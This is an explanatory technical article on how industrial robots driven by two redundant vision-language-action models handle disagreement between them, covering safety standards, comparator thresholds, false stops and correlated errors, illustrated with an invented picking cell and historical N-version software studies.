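# Safe Fallback and Operator Approval When Redundant AI Models Disagree in Industrial Robots

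## How an AI-controlled robot is commanded and stopped

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that handles parts or tools in a workplace closed to the public. Traditionally, an engineer programs its movements in advance and the arm repeats them. In newer systems, an AI model chooses the movements. The model is a neural network that takes in camera images and computes what the arm should do next. A builder can also run two or more such models, called redundant models, on the same task and compare their proposals before the arm moves. When the proposals differ, as they eventually will, the control system must continue despite the disagreement, move the robot to a safe condition by itself, or hold the robot still and ask a person. The best response depends heavily on how fast the arm moves and how long the person takes to answer.

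### Two layers of control

ISO 10218-1, *Robotics*, is the international safety standard for industrial robots. It defines the robot as the arm and its control. A robot application also includes the gripper, the workpieces and the surrounding equipment, and a robot cell adds safeguards such as a fence or a laser scanner.

Such a cell has two layers of control. The task controller, which includes any AI models the robot uses, sets where the robot reaches, how fast it moves and when it closes the gripper to do its job. The safety controller, which has no part in the job, is separate, simpler hardware and software. It monitors a few signals, such as the switch on a gate or the measured speed of the arm, and can stop or limit the robot whatever the task controller commands. Not every manufacturer keeps the layers physically apart. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the general standard for safety-related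 control systems (ISO 13849-1), allows these systems to be separate from the machine's control or an integral part of it. Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) describes both layouts, from two dedicated safety processors to safety channels inside the main computing and communication chips.

Separation matters more once the task controller contains AI. An engineer can check a rule like "gate open, so stop the arm" against every case that can arise. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026), verifying a large neural network that turns camera images into motor commands is infeasible with current tools, because its safety-critical decisions are entangled with the big modules for vision and language. In a factory cell, as in the paper's examples, choosing which object to approach may take vision and language, but a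 few distance or position readings can be enough to tell whether moving forward would cause a collision. The paper's proposed architecture, FEARL, therefore gives the final choice of action to a separate module, which works from those readings and a compact summary of the scene.

### Safety functions, performance levels and two channels

A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately raise the risk of injury. This definition closely follows the basic machinery standard, as quoted in *SISTEMA Cookbook 6* from DGUV, the German accident insurers' association. The usual example is stopping the arm when somebody opens the gate. A designer has to specify such a function in some detail, and the items listed in DGUV's *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023) include the event that triggers it, the reaction that must follow, and the safe state that reaction should reach.

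In *Functional Safety and Industry 4.0*, Meany explains that functional safety is about how confident people can be that a protective system will act when needed. A solid wall also protects people, but it has no parts that must work at the right moment.

Engineers grade this confidence in five performance levels, from a (lowest) to e. Performance level d, which matters most for robots, corresponds to one dangerous failure in every 1 million to 10 million hours of operation, or one in roughly 114 to 1,140 years for a machine running day and night. A risk assessment determines the level each safety function needs, unless a standard for that type of machine already sets it.

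A second label, the category, describes the structure of the safety function. IEEE's *Safety of Machinery* (2023) classes Categories B, 1 and 2 as single-channel structures and Category 3 as redundant. In a typical Category 3 design, the gate has two switches, each connected to its own processor, and either processor can stop the arm alone. If one switch sticks in the "closed" position, the other channel still stops the arm. The defining requirement of Category 3 is that one fault must not cause the loss of the safety function. Texas Instruments adds that once the system has detected the fault, the robot must stay in a safe state until someone corrects the fault. Two channels are not enough to achieve a performance level, which also depends on the reliability of the parts, the share of faults that the system detects, and the precautions against one cause disabling both channels.

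The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 set a blanket requirement of performance level d with a Category 3 structure, or the equivalent under a sister standard. The February 2025 edition, which became a harmonised standard under EU machinery law in September 2026, largely drops this rule, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. Part 2, which covers applications and cells, now gives each safety function its own default level. An emergency stop gets level c. A protective stop, which a gate or scanner triggers, gets level d, as does the function that limits the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 mm/s. A designer who wants to depart from a default must first carry out a more comprehensive risk assessment. Robots too weak to pose a significant hazard fall into a new Class I and usually need only level b.

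Two channels are no longer compulsory for the ordinary, stronger robots either. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview about the draft, lists two options. Level d with Category 3 remains acceptable, but a design can also qualify if its rate of dangerous failures is below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one in 257 years of continuous running. A committee member from the chipmaker Analog Devices says in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the committee took years to settle on this number. A single channel can reach it if its mean time to a dangerous failure is 62 years and its self-tests catch 90% of dangerous faults. The same member had objected to mandatory redundancy partly because, in complex technology, design mistakes are a bigger worry than random part failures. A second copy of a flawed design has the same flaw, and this objection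 applies at least as strongly to AI models.

Even so, the new edition is not looser overall. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025), who chaired the committee, counts more than 20 required safety functions for the robot itself, up from just a few in the 2011 edition.

### What the AI model puts out, and why a builder would run two

The AI models discussed here are mostly vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that turn one or more camera images and a written instruction in plain language into robot movements. Some also use the current positions of the arm's joints as input (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). Developers usually start with a network trained on images and text from the internet, then train it further to imitate recorded robot demonstrations.

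The AI model outputs a short row of numbers. In one set-up in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), these are the linear and angular velocities of the gripper end plus a command to open or close it, or seven numbers for free movement in space. Other models output joint torques or small changes of position. Some produce the numbers one after another, each from a fixed set of values, much as a language model writes text word by word. Others compute continuous values, often by refining random noise in several passes.

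Many VLA models also plan a little way ahead by computing a chunk of successive actions from one set of images. The robot carries out the first few actions, the model computes a new chunk from fresh images, and the unused end of the old chunk overlaps with the start of the new one (*VLA-FAIL*, 2026). Between sets of images, the arm moves without new visual information, which Li and colleagues call a visual "blind spot".

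The row of numbers normally comes without a reason or any warning that it may be wrong. A second model can provide that warning, because if it proposes something quite different, at least one of the two may be in error. A second model can also keep production running, because when one model crashes or answers too late, the other can carry on. A builder may want both, but the two aims conflict. Catching errors means treating every serious difference as a reason to stop, while maintaining uptime means continuing with whichever model still seems to work. With only two models, the system has no majority to identify which one that is, though a third would at least allow a vote.

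### Redundant channels are not redundant models

A pair of AI models has little in common with the duplicated channels safety engineers have long used, except that both are called redundant. Experience with those channels is therefore not evidence that a pair of AI models is equally reliable.

The channels of a safety controller compute the same simple function, which has one right answer. If the gate is open, both must order a stop. If only one does, something is broken, and stopping the arm is always sensible. AI models solve an open-ended task. One may propose to grip a casting from the left and the other from the right, and either grip may be fine. *Making two action heads agree* (2026) cites an earlier finding that disagreement within a group of learned robot policies can be high at points where several actions are valid. A mismatch between AI models is therefore weaker evidence of a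 fault than one between safety channels. Agreement between AI models is also weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, since models with similar training can make the same mistake.

A system that uses AI can still have redundant safety channels. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a prototype on two inexpensive processor boards that duplicates perception, computing and control. A language model translates written safety regulations into explicit conditions, which the duplicated system checks while the robot works. The two sides count as redundant safety channels because they check the same narrow conditions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues present the prototype as a path towards Category 3 and performance level d.

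Two-channel safety control is ordinary factory equipment because the 2011 edition required it in industrial robots for over a decade, but redundant VLA models are mainly a research idea. The broadest evidence on how ready VLA models are for industry is *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal that checked 324 robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Only 3.4% of the models met at least one safety and compliance criterion. About 81% of the papers contained something relevant to reactive, real-time safety, but only one model met that criterion. The best models overall met about 12% of all criteria.

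These figures are probably a little too low. A language model did the grading under strict instructions, and on three papers that a human expert also graded, it missed about 23% of the criteria the expert had credited. The survey also covers only what developers publish, which may lag behind what a few companies run privately. Still, correcting a grading error of that size would not raise 3.4% enough to make the practice common. In the safety literature, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) also classes intervention triggered by a model's uncertainty as immature.

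Much of the research on catching a VLA model's errors does not use a second VLA model. The monitor in *VLA-FAIL* compares successive action chunks from a single model and treats a large mismatch where they overlap as a sign of trouble. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (October 2026) builds on a small classifier that reads the model's internal signals, and uses its prediction to start a simple recovery controller. Other groups have a separate vision-language model judge whether the task is going well. A robot cell that compares the outputs of two full VLA models is a reasonable extrapolation from this work, but no established product does this.

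### The picking cell

The example used here is therefore invented. In the picking cell, a fixed arm lifts 10 kg castings and sets them down elsewhere. Its task controller contains two VLA models that receive the same camera images and instruction. A comparator measures the difference between their proposals and determines whether it counts as a disagreement. Whether or not the models agree, a separate safety controller limits the arm's speed to 1.0 m/s and stops it if anyone opens the gate. An operator sits at a console.

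| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Proposals from each model | 10 per second |
| Persistence time (how long a difference must last before the comparator acts) | 0.2 s |
| Braking time from 1.0 m/s to standstill | 0.4 s |
| Time for an attentive operator to answer | 6 s |

The arm's speed of 1.0 m/s is unremarkable, since Kube and colleagues give a median top speed of 1.1 m/s at the tool for 63 collaborative arms rated for 0.5 to 20 kg. The load is on the heavy side, since the median rating in that group is 5 kg and the gripper's weight also counts towards the rating. The arm is far too fast for the Class I exemptions, so the full requirements apply.

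A new pair of proposals arrives every 0.1 s, so the persistence time of 0.2 s spans two intervals. This lets the comparator ignore a difference that appears in one pair and is gone in the next. If the difference exceeds a set threshold for the full 0.2 s, the comparator reports a disagreement, and the control system can respond in three ways.

When the two AI models disagree, the system can continue by carrying out one of their proposals. It can also fall back, which means taking control away from the AI models without asking anyone and either stopping the arm or handing it to a backup controller, a simple controller whose behaviour engineers have verified in advance. The goal of a fallback is a safe state, in which the risk from the robot, its load and its process stays acceptable without further action. The third option is to hold and ask, in which case the arm waits motionless until the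 operator explicitly permits or refuses a particular proposed movement. If the arm is moving when the disagreement arises, it must first stop automatically. Stopping from full speed takes 0.4 s and, if the arm brakes evenly, 0.2 m of travel.

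## When two movement instructions count as a disagreement

The comparator in the picking cell has to turn two rows of numbers into a yes or a no. The simplest kind computes a distance d(a, b) between command a from model A and command b from model B. It reports a disagreement at time t if that distance has stayed above the threshold θ for the whole persistence time T:

d(a, b) > θ for every pair of proposals from t − T to t

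For gripper velocities, d can be the length of the difference between the two velocity vectors. Here θ is 0.2 m/s, which is illustrative, like the cell's other values. With T at 0.2 s, d has to exceed θ for three pairs of instructions in a row. At full speed the arm covers 0.2 m in those 0.2 s, which doubles its stopping distance.

A full command also contains rotation speeds and a gripper setting. Metres per second, radians per second and "open" have no common scale, so an engineer has to weight them against each other or give each its own threshold. The gripper setting needs its own rule. If the gripper opens in mid-air, the casting falls about 20 cm in 0.2 s, so the damage is probably done by the time the comparator reports a disagreement. It is better to keep the gripper closed until both models output a command to open it.

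### The same rule in an airliner

The Airbus A310 used this kind of comparator for its slats and flaps, the movable wing surfaces that add lift at low speed. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes how two programs ran on different microprocessors while the system continuously compared their outputs. Any difference above a defined threshold disconnected the system after a preset delay. Swedish State Railways used two programs in a similar way around Gothenburg, where signals turned red if the results differed.

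Both systems only had to detect that something had failed, not which program was wrong, because a train can wait at a red signal and the A310 had backup procedures for flying on and landing safely. The programs also had a narrow job. Each setting of the pilot's lever has essentially one right flap position, so a large, lasting difference between two programs is good evidence that one of them has a fault.

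The picking cell can often stop safely too, but its job is much broader. In that cell, the simple rule causes false stops when both proposals are good and fails to flag small differences that matter.

### Correct programs can give different answers

Even software without AI can disagree when nothing is faulty. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989), in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*, identified the reason while studying systems that run several independently written versions of one program. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so two versions that do the same calculation in a different order can get slightly different results. The difference is usually harmless, but when the program compares the result with a fixed limit to decide what to do next, the versions can take different branches.

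Suppose two conventional programs decide whether a robot arm should lift a casting over a barrier or carry it around. The rule is to go over if there is more than 300 mm of free height. From the same sensor reading, one program computes 300.0001 mm and sends the arm up, while the other computes 299.9999 mm and sends it sideways. The outputs are far apart, although neither program has a bug and either route would work.

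Adding a third program and taking a vote does not always help. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, gives an example from Brilliant and colleagues in which one of three program versions takes a different branch from the others at a first limit, and the other two split at a second. The three outputs are all probably acceptable, but they all differ, so there is no majority.

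Rounding only moves the problem to values on either side of a rounding boundary. If both programs round to the nearest millimetre, 300.4999 becomes 300 and 300.5001 becomes 301. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no procedure can fix this as long as each program applies it to its own value without seeing the other's. If a procedure always gave neighbouring whole numbers the same result, then 1 and 2 would share a result, as would 2 and 3, and so on, so every number would get the same result and all the information would be lost. A tolerance can make the problem rarer, and Knight and Leveson gave their programmers a common comparison function for this purpose, but it cannot eliminate the problem.

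How long such a disagreement lasts depends on whether the programs store information from earlier inputs. A program that uses only its current inputs will normally agree with its partner again as soon as the inputs move away from the limit, so a persistence time filters out the disagreement. A program with memory may take longer. The textbook chapter describes one version that has marked a sensor as broken and ignores it from then on, while another version still uses it. These two versions may never agree again, and the only practical remedy is to switch to a backup or a fail-safe system.

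In the picking cell, both models track the same arm, so their proposals usually converge again after they differ. Once the arm is moving the casting over the barrier, neither model is likely to propose going around. But if each model keeps its own list of castings it has rejected as damaged, the lists can differ for the rest of the shift, and no persistence time will fix that.

Brilliant and colleagues also suggested confidence signals. Each version flags its result when a value falls close to a limit, and the voter ignores flagged results. With only two versions, ignoring one result leaves the voter nothing to compare the other with.

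Neural networks have few explicit limits such as "more than 300 mm", but models that build their output from a fixed set of values have something similar, because at each step they choose the value with the highest score. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how a difference in the last digit of a score can change which value is chosen when two are nearly tied. If those two values mean "left" and "right", a rounding error can send the arm to the other side.

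### Random noise and unequal clocks

Many robot models also use randomness on purpose. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) explains that models that refine random noise into actions start each chunk from fresh random numbers. Such a model can produce different plans from the same image, so anyone setting the threshold should first run each model repeatedly on identical images to measure how much its plans vary. If models A and B differ no more than repeated runs of A do, the difference is little evidence that B disagrees with A.

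Randomness can hide a disagreement as well. Suppose model B always proposes to pass an obstacle on the left, while model A switches between left and right with every proposal. Every other pair matches and restarts the timer, so the comparator never reports the disagreement while the arm heads for the obstacle. Counting how many of the last five pairs exceeded the threshold would catch this.

Even a simple counter can have a bug. *Experience With Synchronous and Asynchronous Digital Control Systems* (Regenie, Chacon and Lock, 1986) describes one in NASA's remotely piloted HiMAT aircraft. The counter kept running after it reached its maximum and eventually wrapped around to the start, so the computer treated a permanent failure of the radio link as an intermittent one. Engineers found the bug on the ground.

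Regenie and colleagues describe timing as the larger problem. If redundant computers do not share a clock, each may be at a different point in its cycle and work from slightly different data. The AFTI/F-16, an experimental fighter with three such computers, had nine flight-control failures in 177.2 flight hours, or about one every 20 hours. Seven occurred because the computers switched control modes at slightly different moments and the system classified the resulting differences as faults. The F-8 research aircraft, whose computers were synchronized to within about 10 microseconds, flew about 1,750 hours with no false alarms except those related to hardware problems.

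A much simpler backup system on the F-8 also ran without a common clock and had no trouble, so the lack of a common clock alone did not cause the problems. Regenie and colleagues blame the combination of unequal timing with complex control laws and complex fault management, and a system with two VLA models would also be complex.

AI models are also slower than flight computers. In Black and colleagues' robot set-up, the model took 76 ms to compute a chunk, and the local network added 10 to 20 ms. An arm moving at 1.0 m/s travels about 9 cm in that time. If one model in the picking cell misses a cycle, its proposal is based on an image 0.1 s older than the other's.

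A lag of 0.1 s between two identical models is enough to trigger the comparator. When the arm brakes evenly from 1.0 m/s to standstill in 0.4 s, its speed drops by 0.25 m/s every 0.1 s. The lagging model will therefore command a speed 0.25 m/s higher than the other for 0.3 s. This exceeds both the threshold and the persistence time, so the comparator would report a disagreement on every hard but normal stop.

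Raising the threshold to 0.3 m/s would stop these alarms, and Regenie and colleagues confirm that systems without a common clock need wider tolerances. But it would also hide real differences of the same size. It is better to label each proposal with the time its source image was taken, and to compare only proposals that come from the same image and concern the same moment of the movement. The comparator must then wait for the slower model.

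### Two right answers and a wrong average

Better clocks and fixed random numbers don't stop models from choosing different answers when a task has several correct ones. Suppose a post 4 cm thick stands 0.6 m ahead of the casting, which is 10 cm wide. Model A's proposed path takes the centre of the casting 15 cm to the left of the post's centre, and model B's takes it 15 cm to the right. Half the casting and half the post take up 7 cm of that distance, so both proposals are good and leave 8 cm of free space.

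The comparator receives two velocities of 1.0 m/s, one with a sideways component of about 0.24 m/s to the left and the other with an equal component to the right. The distance between them is 0.49 m/s, more than twice the threshold. After 0.2 s the comparator reports a disagreement and the arm brakes, stopping about 0.2 m short of the post. Nobody is hurt, but this is a false stop because either model alone would have finished the job.

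A control system that averages the two commands does far worse, because the sideways parts cancel and the averaged command sends the robot straight at the post at 0.97 m/s.

Black and colleagues describe the same problem with successive plans from a single model, where one chunk goes above an obstacle and the next goes below it. Blending the two makes the change less abrupt but produces poor actions. In their simulations of 12 fast-moving tasks, a method that averages overlapping chunks did badly even with no delay, because, they say, "averages of valid actions are not necessarily valid". On a real two-armed robot with 100 or 200 ms of added delay, averaging made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

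*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), by contrast, finds that combining predictions made at different times gives more accurate actions on several simulated manipulation tasks. The two results are compatible if averaging helps when predictions scatter around one good answer and hurts when they cluster around two. The average looks the same in both cases, so a control system that cannot tell them apart should carry out one of the proposals and not their mean.

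The AFTI/F-16 already worked roughly like this. Its computers averaged the readings of healthy sensors, which all measure the same true value, but chose a single computer's command for the control surfaces.

### Omron's argument against comparing AI models

If unequal outputs can both be right, it is fair to ask whether a comparator can diagnose an AI system at all. Omron's *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?*, a white paper by two engineers at the Japanese automation company, argues that it cannot. The argument runs as follows:

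1. A redundant system is diagnosed by comparison. Equal inputs with equal outputs count as normal, and equal inputs with unequal outputs count as a fault.
2. That inference holds only for a deterministic system, one in which the same inputs always give the same outputs.
3. An AI system is stochastic, so the same inputs may give the same result or a different one.
4. Looking inside does not help, because faults in the hidden layers of a neural network are hard to find.

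Omron concludes that nobody can judge whether an AI system is in a normal or a failed state, and that AI should not be used in the safety-related parts of a robot's control.

The claim that AI systems are stochastic is the easiest to attack, because their randomness is largely a design choice. In *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026) took trained robot models and replaced the fresh random numbers that the models start from at every step with one fixed set. If a model refines these numbers deterministically, they are its only source of randomness, so fixing them removes it. The fixed set did better than fresh random numbers in 46 of 51 tasks, though Patil and colleagues had searched for a good set, and an arbitrary one might do worse. On an obstacle course, different fixed sets took the robot past the obstacles by different routes.

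Fixing the random numbers does not guarantee identical outputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which a language model answered the same question 1,000 times with random choice switched off and gave 80 different answers. Rounding was again the cause, because the server grouped requests from many users into batches, and the batch size changed the order of the additions. The tiny differences that resulted occasionally changed a word. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

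That software was slower, taking 42 s instead of 26 s on a test workload. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34% and making deliberate random sampling repeatable too. If a robot model that takes 76 ms slowed by the same percentage, it would take 102 ms, slightly too long for the picking cell's ten proposals per second. But a computer that serves only one robot, always with the same batch size, may produce repeatable outputs without special software.

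An engineer can make an AI model repeatable, so that two identical copies should produce the same output when given the same image and the same starting numbers. If their outputs differ, something is broken, such as a memory chip. Comparing the copies will not catch a mistake that both make, such as driving the casting into the post.

When the two models are different, however, Omron's reasoning gives determinism too much weight. If all the random numbers are fixed, model A will always go left and model B will always go right. Both are deterministic, and neither is faulty. Brilliant and colleagues had shown the same for ordinary programs, which use no randomness. Inferring a fault from a difference depends on the task having only one right answer, as it does for a safety gate, and not on determinism.

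The weak point in the argument is therefore its opening premise, that comparison means checking raw outputs for equality and that its purpose is to diagnose a fault. A comparator can instead check whether both movements would clear the post, in which case two very different commands can count as equal. Even when a disagreement doesn't prove a fault, it may make an error likely enough that slowing down or checking further is sensible, much as a doctor orders another test after an ambiguous result.

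Omron also objects that functional safety assumes a constant failure rate in service, while an AI system's error rate changes with its inputs. This objection is harder to answer because fixing the random seed does not make the error rate constant. A comparator of AI models can help the task controller, but it does not replace the safety controller.

### What to compare

Choosing what to compare matters more than setting the exact threshold. A system can compare roughly four things: the commands themselves, the whole paths, the goals, and the predicted consequences.

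Comparing commands directly needs no further calculation and is good for catching gross errors, such as a sudden full-speed command from one model. Joint commands are harder to interpret than gripper velocities, because many arms can hold the gripper in the same place with the elbow in different positions. The effect of a joint error also depends on the joint. A one-degree error at the shoulder moves the gripper by 1.7 cm if the gripper is 1 m from the shoulder, while the same error at a wrist joint 15 cm from the gripper moves it by less than 3 mm.

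Comparing paths means working out where each proposal would take the casting over, say, the next second. This reveals differences that look harmless in a single command. Two velocities that differ by a steady 0.15 m/s never cross the threshold of 0.2 m/s, but after one second they would put the casting in places 15 cm apart. The engineer then has to decide whether timing counts. If both models propose the same route but B starts 0.2 s later, their positions at any moment are up to 20 cm apart. Ignoring timing removes this false alarm, which is fine around a fixed post but dangerous around a moving conveyor.

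Comparing goals means checking which casting each model would pick and where it would place that casting. This ignores harmless differences in route and catches an expensive kind of error, putting the wrong part in the wrong place. But two castings in a bin may be equally good choices, so different goals are not always a problem either. VLA models do not normally output a goal. The system would have to infer it from the end of the action chunk, which may stop well short of the casting, or the developers would have to train the model to output it.

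To compare consequences, the system needs a separate calculation that predicts the result of each movement, such as the smallest clearance or the largest contact force. The table applies each method to two situations. In the first, the models pass the post on opposite sides, as before. In the second, both pass on the left, but A's path keeps the centre of the casting 8 cm from the centre of the post and B's only 6 cm. The minimum distance between centres is 7 cm, so the casting narrowly clears the post on A's path and hits it on B's. The threshold for paths is 5 cm.

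| What the comparator compares | Opposite sides, both safe | Same side, one collision |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper velocities | 0.49 m/s apart: false stop | about 0.03 m/s apart: missed |
| Paths | 30 cm apart: false stop | 2 cm apart: missed |
| Goals | same goal: continues | same goal: missed |
| Predicted clearance | 8 cm and 8 cm: continues | 1 cm and a collision: disagreement |

Comparing commands or paths gives the wrong result in both situations. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the harmless difference is about 15 times larger than the dangerous one. Any threshold low enough to catch the collision will also stop the arm when the models merely choose different sides.

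Contact force shows the same pattern. Suppose A lowers the casting onto a fixture at 0.05 m/s and B at 0.2 m/s. The difference of 0.15 m/s is below the threshold and would hardly matter in free air. If the fixture behaves like a spring with a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, and the only moving mass is the 10 kg casting, the peak impact force is about 35 N for A and 141 N for B. Whether that counts as a disagreement depends on how much force the casting and the fixture can withstand, which no measure of distance between the commands includes.

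Predicted consequences are the best basis for judging disagreement where the system can compute them, but they also make the second model less necessary. A rule that every movement must leave 5 cm of clearance would reject both proposals in the second situation, and it could have rejected A's without B's for comparison. The second model adds more where no simple calculation is available, such as whether a grip on an oily casting will hold. The prediction also depends on an accurate map of the cell. If the post is missing from that map, perhaps because it is hidden from the cameras that feed both models, the system will calculate plenty of clearance for a path that runs straight into it.

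## What agreement and disagreement reveal about errors

Two models can disagree when both are right, as in the example of the post, where both ways around it were safe. Anyone who relies on a comparator is therefore wrong to assume that disagreement means at least one model has made an error. They also assume that agreement means both models are right, which is more dangerous. When both propose the same bad movement, the comparator reports nothing and the arm carries it out.

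Researchers have measured how far both assumptions hold for image classifiers, driving software, conventional programs and language models. None of these systems controls an industrial robot, but the ways they fail together are relevant to robots.

### Two image classifiers and a perfect human

In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) proposed pairing an AI system with a second one, trained separately for the same task, and asking a person whenever the two disagree. They first tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that each have one correct label. The main system was ResNet-50 and the second was VGG-16, both image classifiers that are now about a decade old.

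The two classifiers gave different labels to 11,645 photographs, or 23.3% of the set. ResNet alone was wrong on 25.2%. If a person corrects every disagreement, the error rate falls to 10.7%. Having the person correct the same number of randomly chosen photographs lowers it only to 19.3%, and combining the two models' outputs without a person gives 24.4%. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which photographs a person should check. No person took part in the test, however; Fridman and colleagues assumed that a human would label every disputed photograph correctly, so 10.7% is the best possible result.

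On this task, disagreement always means that at least one model is wrong, because two different labels can't both be correct, but it doesn't show which. ResNet was wrong in 62.4% of the disagreements, and in the rest only VGG was wrong. Fridman and colleagues also tried a more lenient score, which counts a model as right if the correct label is among its top five guesses. By that score, ResNet was wrong in 22.2% of the disagreements, since both models could be right while ranking different labels first. The lenient score is closer to the situation of a robot that can grip a casting in several good ways.

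Agreement between ResNet and VGG was not a reliable sign that a label was correct. The models agreed on 76.7% of the photographs, but they gave the same wrong label to 10.7% of all the photographs, so about one agreement in seven was wrong. Agreement was still useful, because ResNet's error rate was 14% when VGG agreed with it, compared with 25.2% overall.

The published rates also show how often both models were wrong, whether or not they chose the same label. They agreed on the right label for 66.0% of the photographs, so at least one was wrong on 34.0%. ResNet's error rate was 25.2% and VGG's was 29.0%. These add up to 54.2%, which counts the joint errors twice, so both models were wrong on 54.2 − 34.0 = 20.2% of the photographs. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 25.2% × 29.0% = 7.3%. VGG mislabeled about four out of five of the photographs that ResNet mislabeled,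 although Fridman and colleagues were struck by how differently the two similar networks failed.

### Why most alarms can be false

The second test compared the steering of Tesla's first-generation Autopilot with that of a neural network trained on 420 hours of Autopilot driving recorded in 16 cars. The comparator added up the difference between the two steering angles over one second and raised an alarm if the total exceeded a threshold.

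Fridman and colleagues had no list of Autopilot's errors, so they used disengagements instead, the 6,500 moments when the driver or Autopilot itself ended automated steering. This is a rough substitute, because a driver may also take over for unrelated reasons, such as leaving the motorway. The comparator predicted disengagements with 90.4% accuracy on a test set with equal shares of disengagement periods and other driving. In the abstract, they describe this as predicting 90.4% of the disengagements, but the figure is one minus the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate.

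Ordinary driving has a very different mix of disengagement windows and other windows. Each disengagement period ran from five seconds before the event to one second after it, and the 6,500 periods fill 10.8 of the 420 hours, or about 2.6%. Suppose the comparator misses 9.6% of disengagement windows and wrongly flags 9.6% of the others. Of 1,000 one-second windows from an ordinary drive, 26 fall in a disengagement period, and the comparator flags about 24 of them. It also flags about 94 of the other 974, so 24 of its 118 alarms are correct, or about one in five.

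The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of situations that are really bad, h the share of bad situations that the comparator flags, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags. If a robot makes a mistake on 1% of castings and the comparator is as accurate as the one in the driving test, fewer than one alarm in eleven is right. The remedy is to reduce f, for example by comparing predicted clearances instead of raw commands.

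The same comparator looks much more reliable when it raises no alarm. Only two or three of the 882 windows without an alarm belong to a disengagement, which is about 0.3%, compared with 2.6% for driving in general. False alarms also caused little disruption in this set-up because the in-car version only displayed a warning on a screen, whereas each false alarm in the picking cell stops the arm.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

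Engineers debated what agreement between programs reveals about errors long before they used neural networks. If separately written programs fail independently, the chance that two fail on the same input is the product of their failure rates, which is tiny for good programs. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs do fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write the same missile-defence program from one specification. The program reads simulated radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor.

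Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on one million more and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. On average, the students' programs failed on only 0.07% of the tests, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, and eight failed together in two of those. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126 tests with multiple failures. The z statistic, which measures the distance from the expected number in standard deviations, was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

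Copying probably doesn't explain the common faults, since they involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. The students had made the same subtle mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle point is 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 tests and another fail 37, and the first program also failed all 37 of those.

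Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of running several versions of a program, and three former students objected to the result. They said the programmers had worked too casually, tested too little and solved too small a problem, and argued that a stricter method would have removed most of the faults. In their own six-program experiment, only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

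In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested independence. A later NASA-led experiment, whose team included one of the critics, did test it, using 20 programs from four universities and a method close to UCLA's. Its results also contradicted independence. The reply is partisan and gives the critics' case only in selected quotations, but the NASA result is hard to dismiss. The complaint about student programmers is fair, though it also applies to the critics' own experiments.

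Redundancy can still improve reliability. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that a voting trio of the 27 programs is on average about ten times more reliable than a single program. However, some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a builder can't infer the reliability of a particular set of models from the average.

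### Hard inputs and the arithmetic of shared errors

Separate teams can produce joint failures without sharing anything except the problem. Littlewood and colleagues explain this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x, which is a measure of how difficult x is. For any particular x, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

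P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The probability that both models fail on the same input is the square of the mean failure probability plus the variance of that probability across inputs. Multiplying the two models' failure rates leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 5% of the castings in the picking cell are oily, and that each model chooses a bad grip on 20% of the oily castings and never on a dry one. Each model then errs on 1% of all castings. If the models err independently on oily castings, both err on 4% of them (20% × 20%), which is 0.2% of all castings, or one in 500. That is 20 times the rate of one in 10,000 obtained by multiplying the overall error rates (1% × 1%).

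This is a common-cause error, an error that several models make together because they share data, sensors or design or, as here, because the input is hard. Whatever the cause, if model B shares a fifth of model A's errors, and A is wrong on 1% of castings, both are wrong on one casting in 500.

| Per 1,000 castings | Independent errors | A fifth of the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Only one model errs | 19.8 | 16 |
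| Both models err | 0.1 | 2 |

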